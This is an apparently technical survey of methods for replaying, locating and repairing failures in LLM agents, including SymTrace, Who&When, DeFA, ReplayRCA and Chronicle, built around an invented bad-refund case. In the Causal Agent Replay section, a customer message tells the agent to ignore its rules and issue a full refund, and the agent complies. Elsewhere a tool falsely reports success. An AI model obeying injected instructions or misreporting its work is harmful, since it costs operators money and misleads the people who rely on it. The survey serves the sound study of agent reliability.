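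An engineer who only wants to repeat the result can rerun the task and see whether the customer gets $48,213 again. If the error happens once in 200 attempts, reproducing it could take hundreds of runs. A different mistake could also produce the same amount.

Software can repeat the path by returning the stored result of every model call and tool call, including the reply that contained 48213. The run always ends the same way and transfers no money. The engineer can inspect the program at each step but can't find out whether a new prompt would help, because the model never runs.

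To test a new prompt, the engineer has to restore the state just before "set amount" and run the agent live from there, as with a LangGraph checkpoint. The model may then enter the right amount by chance, even if the new prompt makes no difference.

### What a replay has to capture

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a system called SymTrace that replays the start of a run and then continues live. It stores each run as

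S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

where T is the task, s₀ the starting state and c the configuration. G is a graph of the events and their dependencies, and O is the order in which they happened. The system needs both because the graph may allow parallel events to happen in several orders. R holds the request and result of every model call and tool call, including full prompts, model settings and tool arguments.

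SymTrace replays a run by restarting the program and returning stored results, much as durable execution does to recover from a crash. It stops if a request doesn't match the record. Unlike durable execution, SymTrace lets the engineer choose the step at which it switches to live calls.

The replayed part is valid under four conditions:

1. The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same.
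2. The code between calls always does the same thing when it gets the same results.
3. The record includes everything that affected the run, including outside input and scheduling decisions.
4. The software checks each request before returning a stored result.

The live part also depends on the state of external systems. Suppose an engineer replays the refund up to step 5 to test a new email prompt. SymTrace returns the stored payment confirmation without paying anyone. If the email step looks up the payment in a fresh test shop, it won't find one. The engineer has to load a copy of the shop's database from just after the payment, or reset the test shop and make the payment there again.

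### Reproducing 536 failures

Luan and colleagues gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems: AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Three people independently marked the earliest step at which each failure could have been corrected, and all three chose the same step in 74% of cases. A fourth person made the final decision.

The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times by rerunning the whole task, and three times by replaying the run up to the marked step and continuing live. They used the model deepseek-v4-flash at temperature zero throughout. A language model judged whether each new run had failed in the same way, meaning that it gave a wrong answer and made the same specific mistake.

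| | Full rerun | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| Single executions that reproduced the failure | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Failures reproduced in all three executions | 41.42% | 52.43% |

All 6,159 stored events that SymTrace reused matched the originals, so errors in the replayed part don't explain why replay fell short of 100%. The marked step and everything after it ran live, so the model had to make the faulty decision again. In one task, three replays with identical beginnings led to three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia returned data during the original run but rejected the request during the replay because of a traffic limit.

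Most replays also had little to preserve. In 71% of cases, SymTrace reused only two or three events before going live. Its advantage over a full rerun was larger when it could reuse more:

| Events reused | Gain for single executions | Gain for all three executions |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 9.80 points | 6.82 points |
| 4–8 | 17.76 points | 18.69 points |
| 9 or more | 25.69 points | 27.08 points |

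The researchers checked 72 of the judge's decisions and found five clear errors and three uncertain cases. In all five errors, the judge had rejected a genuine reproduction, so the true reproduction rates may be slightly higher.

If every replay had an independent 81% chance of reproducing the failure, all three replays would reproduce it about 53% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. So the misses were probably spread over many failures instead of coming from a few that never reproduce. One replay without the failure is therefore weak evidence that it can't be reproduced, and several are worth trying.

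The replay figures also depend on knowing the right step in advance, since SymTrace took it from the human labels. An engineer still looking for the cause would have to guess where to switch to live calls.

### Repairs and lucky reruns

Luan and colleagues next tested ways of repairing the same 536 failures. A repair counted if the benchmark's own checker accepted the new result.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
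|---|---|---|
| Full rerun without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun, asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun, with general criticism of the failed answer | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay with general advice at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay with general advice at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay with specific advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

A successful rerun is poor evidence of a fix. In the first row, 37 of the 536 failures succeeded when rerun, although nobody had changed the agents. An engineer who had made a useless change to the prompt would probably have seen about as many successes and might have credited the change.

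One of these "repairs" didn't solve the task. The agents were asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but they couldn't get the weather data from the web pages. On a rerun they still couldn't read the data, and they answered 30% while stating that they had relied on general historical patterns. The answer was correct, and the checker accepted it.

The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. An engineer who changed the prompt and then saw a working task fail could easily blame the change, even if the failure was due to chance. To separate the two, the engineer has to run the old and new versions several times from the same saved state.

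The targeted method in the last row looks for four kinds of symptom: breaking an instruction, repeating steps without progress, continuing after an unresolved error, and acting against a stated plan. Fixed rules flag possible symptoms, such as a second request for the same web page. A language model can then reject flags but can't add new ones. When a step scores high enough, SymTrace replays the run up to that point and tells the agent to reconsider, listing the symptoms and the evidence.

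The rules and the judging model in this method used only the task and the trace, without the human labels, the correct answers or the checker's verdicts. The 20.15% is therefore a fairer estimate of what an engineer could get from a new failure than the 80.78% reproduction rate, which depended on the labels.

The targeted method beat the others on all three systems, so its lead is unlikely to be chance. But it both chose steps better and gave more specific advice than the random-step method, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. It also found a suspicious step in all 536 failed runs, but the researchers didn't report how often it would interrupt a successful one. That matters because the method is meant to work while agents are running, and regenerating part of a good run could make it fail.

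The low success rate of full reruns may also reflect problems with the test setup. In two of the four failures the researchers describe in detail, the agents had a placeholder such as `__SHOPPING__` instead of the test shop's address, so rerunning the same task couldn't give them access to the shop. For CrewAI, the paper counts 254 API calls during at least 538 full reruns, so either the count is incomplete or many reruns ended without a call. The results support the warning about lucky repairs, but 6.90% is probably a poor estimate of how often a rerun succeeds in a working system.

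### Replays that match and still differ

Comparing the final results of a run and its replay can also miss a difference that affects later work. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, November 2026) examines this problem in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for messages, payments, music and other everyday tasks. It reports on all 71 failed runs from an archive of an older GPT-4o agent. Liu and Lu reran the agent's recorded code without calling a model, so any difference had to come from the environment or the program.

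They replayed every run in two ways. One used the declared settings, with the random-number generator set once at the start. The other reset the generator before every step. The number of runs that matched depended heavily on what they compared:

| What had to match the original | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and the checker's verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
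| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run never finished within the time limit, so its final state remained unknown.

With the declared settings, 24 runs printed different text but made the same database changes and got the same verdict. The text differed because the expiry times varied in the login tokens, the strings that prove a user has logged in. These replays were good enough for checking the final database. But a live agent reads the printed text and might react to a change in it, so Liu and Lu don't recommend simply ignoring such differences.

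In four other runs, the printed output and the verdict matched but the database didn't. The phone app's tables contained different data, including password reset codes. The checker was right to give the same verdict, because it tests only whether the agent did the task, which doesn't depend on every field in the database.

In a more worrying case, both replays of a run with 65 steps and 20 logins passed every check, matching the original's printed output, database changes and verdict. But the replays' random-number generators were in different states, which none of the checks covered. Liu and Lu then added the same request for a password reset code to each replay. Both returned the same response but stored different codes. When they set both generators to the same state before the request, the stored codes matched.

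Different reset codes may be harmless, but another hidden difference in the same run changed the result of a later action. All 20 logins produced the same token when the generator was reset before every step, but each produced a new one with the declared settings. Liu and Lu added a program that logged out the latest token and then used the first token to change a playlist. In the replay with identical tokens, the change failed because logging out had also made the first token invalid. The first token still worked in the other replay, so the change succeeded. The list of invalid tokens was not in the database they had compared.

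If the added program had been a proposed fix, it would have worked in one replay and failed in the other. SymTrace might have rejected one of these replays, because it compares every request and earlier requests contained different tokens. Liu and Lu didn't test this. They found only one such run, in an old version of AppWorld, so their result shows that hidden state can matter but not how often.

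### Choosing what to match

An engineer should decide what has to match from what the replay is for:

| Purpose | What has to match | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what happened | The recorded path, with no live calls | The stored reply contains 48213 |
| Confirm that a failure still occurs | The type of mistake, over many live runs | The model enters the order number as the amount |
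| Check the final outcome | The relevant records and the verdict | The customer received $48,213 |
| Test a change to one step | Everything the model reads before that step, and any state that later steps use | The same order record and policy, a valid login, and no earlier refund |
| Debug the software that serves the model | The exact output | Every token of the reply |

Testing a change requires the most complete match, because the new version may use something the original run never touched. A replay that was adequate for testing the amount may not be adequate for testing a fix that looks up past refunds.

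The timing of the comparison also matters. In AppWorld, running the checker could change which database the export tool read from. If Liu and Lu had compared the exported data only after the check, they would have wrongly rejected ten of the 68 matching replays in which the generator was reset. Saving a copy of the state before running the checker avoids this error.

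## Can the step that caused a failure be found?

To replay a run from just before its mistake, an engineer has to know where the mistake was. SymTrace relied on human labels to locate it, but new failures don't come with labels. Language models can search the trace, though on long runs they usually name the wrong step. Restarting the agent from different points gives better evidence but takes far more computation.

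Researchers call the search for the decisive step failure attribution. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition, in which the decisive step is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the original refund, that is step 3, "set amount," although the harm appeared at step 4.

The definition matters more when a later step could have caught the mistake. If a second model checks the amount before payment and misses the error, the decisive step by the definition above is still "set amount." Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable, and blame a checker that misses an error it was responsible for catching. Both answers are useful because an engineer could fix either step, but a benchmark that accepts only one will mark the other wrong.

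### Types of failure

Knowing what kind of failure occurred can narrow the search. Huo and colleagues report that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of failure in more than 1,600 traces of multi-agent systems. The types cover faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate verification. An amount field that accepts any number would be a design fault, and a checker that passes 48213 would be a verification failure. The type suggests what to fix, but an engineer still has to find the step that caused the failure.

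### Who&When and its successor

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used benchmark for this problem. It has 184 failed runs, labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The runs come from some systems built by hand and others generated by an algorithm.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* tested three ways of using a language model to find the mistake in a failed run. The model either read the whole run at once, went through it step by step until it found the mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the mistake. The best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of runs but the exact step in only 14.2%. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did not solve the problem.

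The 14.2% was hardly better than guessing. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *RECAST* that a randomly chosen step was right about 13% of the time overall, with about 16% for the generated systems and 6% for the hand-built ones.

Some of the runs are also poor tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 45% of the hand-built failures, the model provider's content filter crashed the run. The harness then gave a final answer that no agent had produced, so a label that names an agent as the cause can't describe these failures.

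*Who&When Pro* avoids disputed labels by creating the failures. Its pipeline replays the first part of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, so the step that caused the failure is known. This produced 12,326 failed runs. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than one that arose naturally. *LongRCA Bench* instead uses 1,140 long runs that failed without any inserted error.

### Following an error back to its source

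Later steps often look worse than the original mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page and spends the following steps trying to recover. A judge that scores each step separately may pick one of those failed attempts as the cause instead of the click.

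The method estimates how much each later step drew on each earlier one, using the attention patterns of a model that reads the trace. It then passes some of the suspicion about a step to the earlier steps it depended on.

Deng and colleagues use a language model to map these dependencies explicitly. Their system, DeFA, works as follows:

1. It links steps that pass information to each other, such as a tool request and its result, or a retrieved number and a later calculation.
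2. It flags steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspicious step got its information and what later steps did with the result.
4. A model compares the candidates and picks the decisive step.

In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. A web agent retrieved the correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth on one list, so the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA followed the links from step 12 to 16 to 19 and correctly identified step 16 as the cause.

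The links seem to help. When the researchers hid them from the model in the last stage but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. DeFA has to infer many links from the text and can miss some. An orchestrator that recorded what each step read and wrote, as Mraz and colleagues propose, could supply some of the links directly.

### Scores in autumn 2026

These are the shares of runs in which each method named the exact step:

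| Test set | Random guess | Deng and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs | About 13% | 52.7% | 41.6% | – |
| Who&When, generated systems | 16.4% | – | 45.4% | 47.6% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 5.8% | – | 33.3% | 34.5% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent runs | 12.5% | – | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One runs | 5.9% | – | 27.0% | 23.2% |
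| Who&When Pro, text runs | 25.7% | 80.3% | 91.4% | – |

The scores in a row aren't strictly comparable. On Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues used 300 runs, while Jin and colleagues tested on 1,251 after training on others from the same benchmark. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of each set, so their score for the hand-built systems is based on only 29 runs. The last column comes from tests with the model Qwen3.5-9B.

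One simple method, having a model read the whole run at once, scored about 70% on Who&When Pro in tests by Deng and colleagues but 21% to 33% in those by Jin and colleagues. Differences in the models, the selection of runs and the scoring may therefore matter as much as the attribution method.

All these methods still beat random guessing by a wide margin, which is clear progress since 2025. But the high scores come from planted errors, and the steps that cause naturally occurring failures remain difficult to find. On Who&When runs with 33 steps or more, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time, and runs of that length are common in software work.

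A model that finds the step may also fail to identify the type of error. On the text runs of Who&When Pro, DeFA chose the right type from the benchmark's list at most 41% of the time.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* attributes much of the models' apparent weakness to benchmarks that assume each failure has a single cause. That is plausible for cases like the refund with a checker, where either of two steps could reasonably be called decisive. But a judge that picks a harmless step would still be wrong if the benchmark accepted more than one cause.

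### What fuller records add

Chen and colleagues test most directly whether better records help. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and one coding agent. Unlike Who&When, it includes everything each agent read as well as what it wrote. It also includes each run's metadata, such as the task, the agents' settings and the system's code.

They removed parts of the record and had the same kind of judge, an agent that could search the trace, look for the decisive step:

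| What the judge had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| The full trace and a system it could rerun | 67% | 33% |

The full trace raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, a relative increase of 76%. The runs were the same and only the record changed, so this is good evidence for storing the inputs to every model call. OpenTelemetry leaves out those inputs by default.

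The benefit of a runnable system is less certain. With one, the judge could restart the run at a suspicious step and test alternatives, but it reached the right answer in only about seven more of the 220 runs. Chen and colleagues mostly used single-step tests, so more thorough tests might help more.

The judge also had the correct answer to each task. Without it, accuracy fell to 26% with the full trace and 28% with the runnable system. An engineer investigating a production failure often has no correct answer to compare with.

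Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, whose lead agent plans the work and replans when it gets stuck. Judges found the decisive step in 8% of cases when it came in the first third of the run and in 52% when it came in the last third.

The labels also have limits, since the experts' agreement on the decisive step was 0.64 before they discussed their disagreements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

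A complete record also helps only if someone uses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, or nearly two-thirds of all failed runs, no agent acted on that evidence.

### Restarting from every step

Instead of asking a judge where a run went wrong, researchers can measure when the agent lost its chance of success. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, write h_t for the history after step t and define its value as

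V(h_t) = the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from h_t

The loss at step t is then

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss.

Suppose the refund agent enters a wrong amount once in 200 attempts, and the checker catches 90% of errors, and every error it catches is corrected. Before "set amount," the chance of a correct refund is 99.95%. After the agent enters the wrong amount, 48213, the chance is 90%, and after the checker misses the error, it is zero. By this definition, the check is therefore the decisive step. If the checker caught only 40% of errors, the decisive step would be "set amount."

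Shen and colleagues applied this to 47 failed runs of a coding agent. They restored the files as they stood after various steps and let the agent continue, restarting each run an average of 331 times. They then had four OpenAI models read the same runs and identify the first mistake in each.

The measured chance of success didn't fall at 66% of the steps that the judges named. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. The two newest judges, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Those may have been real mistakes that the agent recovered from, but reporting them does little to help an engineer find the cause of a failure.

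The exact numbers are uncertain. The researchers fully confirmed the location of the largest drop in only 13 of the 47 runs. They measured many of the labeled steps with just 16 restarts on each side, so noise could have hidden small drops.

A more basic limitation is that the method measures each step against the agent's usual behavior, so it can't find the cause of failures that happen every time, which an engineer would probably most want to fix. If an outdated policy made the agent set the wrong amount every time, its chance of success would be zero from the start, and no step could lower it. Shen and colleagues excluded tasks the agent almost always failed or almost always completed, keeping only 21 of 150.

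The measurements were still useful for deciding when to abandon a run. Stopping at the measured point and starting over raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, whereas doing so at the point a judge labelled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

### Changing one decision

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, has the model make one decision again and compares the outcomes. The software keeps every step before step k as recorded, redraws step k from the same model, and lets the agent finish. It does this K times. For a run that ended badly, the effect of step k is

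effect_k = 1 − (number of bad outcomes) / K

In the original refund, which had no checker, redrawing "set amount" would lead to a bad outcome about once in 200 attempts, so the step's effect would be 0.995. But redrawing "look up order" would have the same effect, because the agent would then set the amount again. Redrawing "pay" would change nothing if the model reused the amount it had already set.

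Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval entirely above zero. For the refund, that step is "set amount." In Shah's own example, a customer message tells the agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Shah picks the decision to pay rather than the tool call that carried it out.

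Some failures need two mistakes, such as a wrong amount and a missed check. Shah tested this with a synthetic three-step model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each of them goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn:

| Steps kept as they were in the failed run | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
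| Only the first | 0.30 |
| Only the second | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Shah splits the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each step adds across every possible order. If we keep the first mistake before the second, it raises the chance of a bad outcome by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.30. If we keep it after the second, it raises the chance by 0.70, from 0.30 to 1. The first mistake's share is therefore the average, 0.455. The second mistake gets the same share, for a total of 0.91.

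Shah's software estimated these shares by sampling and got 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for the irrelevant third step. Redrawing one step at a time would have given effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to far more than the total.

This shows that the calculation works when the causes are known, but Shah didn't measure its accuracy on real agent failures. The method also can't safely rerun tools with real side effects, such as live payments. Neither redrawing a decision nor restarting the agent will reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Shah's software has other operations for such cases, including replacing a tool's result. For example, an engineer could give the agent the current refund policy and see whether the refund amount changes.

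### A repair in a different place

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test whether a proposed correction works. A model reads a failed run and replaces one action a_t with another, a′. The software restores the state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It also repeats the original action five times from the same state, as a placebo. The score is

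repair = success rate with a′ − success rate with a_t

The placebo controls for lucky recoveries, like those Luan and colleagues saw in full reruns. When Canale and Soulis repeated the original actions at random steps, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

The benchmark has 62 failures from a simulated online shop. Unlike Shen and colleagues, Canale and Soulis chose failures that agents tended to repeat. Grok 4.7 improved the success rate the most of 13 models, by 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable.

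A repair can succeed without correcting the original mistake. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 could repair the run, but so could entering the right amount at step 40. Correcting the amount helps this customer, but to protect the next one, an engineer has to find out why the agent skipped the policy.

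The models disagreed in this way about a run that failed because of a missing or incomplete email about late deliveries:

| Proposed change | Models | Successes after the change | Successes with the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
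| Change a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first two changes both helped, so a successful repair couldn't show which step was the original cause. The last change made things worse.

Guessing also works less well when repairs are tested. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step as the cause is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing sets of labeled failures. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

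The same model did worse when it had to intervene during a run. It could act only once, before an irreversible action and without knowing how the run would end, and it improved the success rate on the same failures by only 30.6 points. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks. How well a model explains past failures may therefore be a poor guide to whether it should approve payments.

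### Finding bugs with a debugger

Engineers can also search for the cause themselves. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger for coding agents. It can pause a run before or after a model call or tool call, and the engineer can edit the prompt or the call before continuing. The debugger also summarizes each event in a sentence and shows how the agent changed the code during the run.

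In a study of twelve computer science students and PhD candidates, half used AgentStepper and half read ordinary logs. Participants had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs in the software around the model. The researchers excluded one AgentStepper user from these tasks because of prior experience with the agents. The AgentStepper group found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts (60%), and the log group in 2 of 12 (17%).

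On each of the two tasks, three of five people succeeded with AgentStepper and one of six succeeded without it. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would occur by chance about one time in five. Hutter and Pradel call the difference statistically significant on both tasks, which seems too strong.

The study offers a plausible reason for the gap. In one run, a tool reported success although it hadn't changed the code. AgentStepper showed directly that the code was unchanged, while people reading the logs had to notice that the success message was false. On a separate task that tested how well people understood a run, the two groups scored almost the same (67% and 64%).

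Participants examined recorded runs that the researchers had loaded into the debugger, so the results are little evidence of whether pausing an agent and editing its prompts helps. The bugs were also in ordinary program code. Seeing each change might be less useful for learning why a model entered 48213, because the trace already shows the wrong amount.

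## Do recorded failures lead to better agents?

Finding the faulty step helps the next customer only if someone uses it to make a lasting change. A recorded failure can become a test that catches the same mistake if it returns, and this works well when the fix is in ordinary code. Evidence is mixed on whether agents also get better at tasks they haven't failed before, and companies have published little about what happens in production.

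### From a bad refund to a test

Suppose an engineer decides to fix the payment tool after the $48,213 refund:

1. Preserve the run. The engineer saves the request, the order record with the price of $40, the policy, the model's reply containing 48213, and the call to the payment tool.
2. State what should have happened. The customer should have received $40, and the tool should never pay more than the price.
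3. Change one part. The new payment tool rejects any amount above the price paid.
4. Test against the record. The software returns the stored order, policy and model reply, but runs the new tool live with a fake payment service.
5. Test on fresh cases that differ from the recorded one.

A model that writes the test may treat the existing behavior as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted 60,780 faults in 145 past code changes and had models generate tests for them. The tests locked in 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, meaning the tests would fail once someone corrected the code. This happened more often than the tests revealed faults. For the refund, such a test might expect the tool to pay $48,213. The expected amount should come from the order record and the policy instead.

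### Cut-point replay

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents software for testing a change to an agent against a recorded run. Whenever the agent crosses a boundary, by calling the model, calling a tool or choosing a route, the software saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. In cut-point replay, the engineer chooses which crossings run live with new code, and the software returns recorded results for the rest. If the new code crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the original did, the replay stops.

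In one example, a request to trade about $1,000 of stock becomes a sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. At roughly $190 a share, the agent should have sold about five. The fix limits the value of an order. Here is how two kinds of test treat the fixed code:

| Point in the run | Every call replaced by its recording | Cut-point replay |
|---|---|---|
| First model call | Recorded request to sell 1,000 shares | Same recorded request |
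| Order tool | Recorded sale of 1,000 shares | New tool runs and blocks the sale |
| Second model call | Recorded reply | Model call runs live |
| Verdict on the fix | Fail | Pass |

If the test replaces every call, the order tool never runs. The test gets the recorded sale whether or not the limit exists, so both the old code and the fixed code fail. Such a test can still check the code between calls, but not a fix inside one.

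Chawla and Koul tried both kinds of test on six incidents: a refund that used the order number as the amount, as in the invented case here, a wrong currency, the stock sale, an email to too many people, a substituted bank account and a deleted production file. In all six, cut-point replay failed the faulty code and passed both the fix and a harmless rewording. They wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how many real faults it would catch.

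They also made 192 small alterations to the fixed tools, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to," to see which ones the tests would notice:

| Effect of the alteration on the recorded input | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Let the unsafe action through or otherwise changed what the test checks | 51 | 51 |
| Changed other details, such as a status label, but still blocked the action | 31 | 0 |
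| None | 110 | 0 |

The tests caught 51 (62%) of the 82 alterations that changed behavior on the recorded input, including every one that let the unsafe action through. Tests that replaced every call with its recording caught none of the 192 alterations.

The 110 alterations with no effect show the limits of having one input per incident. The refund recording tests only what happens when the model enters 48213 for a $40 order. A tool that rejected amounts above $10,000 would pass this test, and so would one that rejected every refund. Fresh cases can expose such fixes:

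| Fresh case | Right outcome | Faulty fix it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| $40 refund on a $40 order | Pay | Rejecting every refund |
| $400 refund on a $40 order | Reject | Using the same limit for all orders |
| $40 refund on an order the shop has already refunded | Reject | Ignoring past refunds |
| $40 refund when the customer returned only a $15 item | Reject | Checking only the order total |

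An engineer can write the tool results for such cases by hand. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) did this for an agent that investigates cloud outages, which avoided setting up test accounts with particular faults. However, real tools may respond differently from what the engineer imagined.

Chronicle's benchmark also uses a fixed stand-in for the model, so it doesn't show how the tests would behave with a live model. This matters most when the fix is a new prompt, because the "set amount" step then has to run live many times.

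Each of the six incidents has three steps, and none includes loops, retries or multiple agents. Chronicle can't yet record parallel tool calls. The developer also has to mark every boundary, because an unmarked call to a clock or database runs live and may change the result.

### Rescuing one run

Three other systems use records to repair or rerun a failed task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system that repairs faults while the agent is working. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PROBE, which writes a hint for another attempt after a run fails. The system in *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits a failed run to test a suspected cause.

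| System | What it does | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh Babu and Agrawal | Chooses a remedy for each type of fault, within a budget | 98.8% of simulated task runs, most with a chance of planted faults | 94.5% with plain retries |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gives the agent a structured hint and one more attempt | 21.8% of 257 failed runs | 9.3% with a summary of the trace; 2.3% with only the failed result |
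| Ma and colleagues | Edits a plan or instruction and restarts from there | 17.6% to 49.0% of restarted attempts, depending on the tasks | 0% on one set of web tasks when agents revised their final answers |

The self-healing orchestrator repeats a call after a timeout, repairs badly formed arguments, and fetches new documents when the old ones are out of date. Its advantage over plain retries was largest with one recovery attempt (94.0% against 85.3%) and shrank to less than a percentage point with five. Choosing the right remedy therefore mainly saves attempts, at least for the kinds of fault the remedies were designed to handle. In a small test with a live model, every method completed all 15 tasks.

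Recording traces made no difference to this system's success rate, which was 99.3% with or without them. Checking the results mattered more. When tools returned wrong but plausible results, systems without a verifier gave an undetected wrong answer 13% to 18% of the time, while the one with a verifier gave none. Suresh Babu and Agrawal recommend stricter recovery rules for actions that can't be undone, such as purchases.

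PROBE's hints specify what to revisit, what to do, how to check the result and when to stop. In one case, an agent submitted its repair of an online service before checking that registration worked. The hint was to compare two port settings, correct any mismatch and test registration again before submitting.

PROBE identified the right type of cause in 65% of the failed runs but rescued only 22%. When agents had failed to check their work, it was right in 81 of 83 cases and rescued 21 of those runs. For failures around submitting a patch, it was right in 12 of 35 cases but rescued 15, so at least three runs succeeded despite a wrong diagnosis. A successful retry is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct, as with the lucky reruns in Luan and colleagues' study. Zhao and colleagues also built a prototype for Microsoft's incident system, but they haven't measured its effect on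 live incidents.

DoVer divides a failed run wherever the agent made a new plan, then proposes a cause for each part. To test a cause, it edits the lead agent's plan or instructions and runs the rest of the task three times. It counts the cause as confirmed if at least two of those runs succeed. On two sets of harder web tasks, 58% and 67% of these tests were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't or didn't carry out the new instruction.

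The comparison with agents that revised their final answers doesn't show how many runs would have succeeded if restarted without an edit. Such restarts sometimes succeeded in Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, so DoVer's gains may be partly luck.

The inconclusive tests did lead to a lasting improvement. They showed that the web-browsing agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or read PDFs properly. After the researchers fixed both problems, DoVer could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive. Otherwise, PROBE and DoVer mostly benefit only the run they recover.

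### Having a model revise the harness

Several systems from 2026 try to make lasting changes automatically. A model reads traces of failed runs and rewrites the agent's prompts, tools or control code, leaving the agent's own model unchanged.

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each of three models revise its own harness. The system grouped failures with similar causes, and the model proposed small edits. For example, MiniMax M2.5 often ended a task without producing the required file. The accepted edits added instructions to create a first version early and to change approach after 50 tool messages.

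Zhang and colleagues kept an edit only if it improved results on at least one of two sets of tasks without worsening results on the other. They gave the model traces from only one set. On the other set, the success rate rose by 1.5 to 36.7 percentage points across nine combinations of models and benchmarks. But they also used those tasks to decide which edits to keep, so the gains probably overstate the improvement on new tasks. The agents also started with a deliberately minimal harness, which left plenty of easy improvements to find.

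*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used a stricter test on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents complete through a command line. It used 45 tasks to revise the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 only for the final test. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4's score didn't change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. The same kind of revision had produced clear gains on the tasks used to develop it, a strong sign that the edits fit those tasks too closely. With only 34 test tasks, though, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

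Other systems did improve results on new tasks. In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 revise harnesses for weaker models. Before testing an edit, Claude wrote down which tasks should improve, which currently successful tasks must not get worse, and how to confirm that the edit took effect. The last check is useful because an edit can have no effect. In one example, the harness already contained the right guidance but never put it in the prompt. Adding it to the prompt fixed the target task but broke related ones, so Claude rejected the edit and tried again.

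These are the average scores on test tasks across three simulated environments:

| Model running the agent | Minimal prompt | Best competing method | Trace-to-Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.7 | 76.7 | 89.4 |
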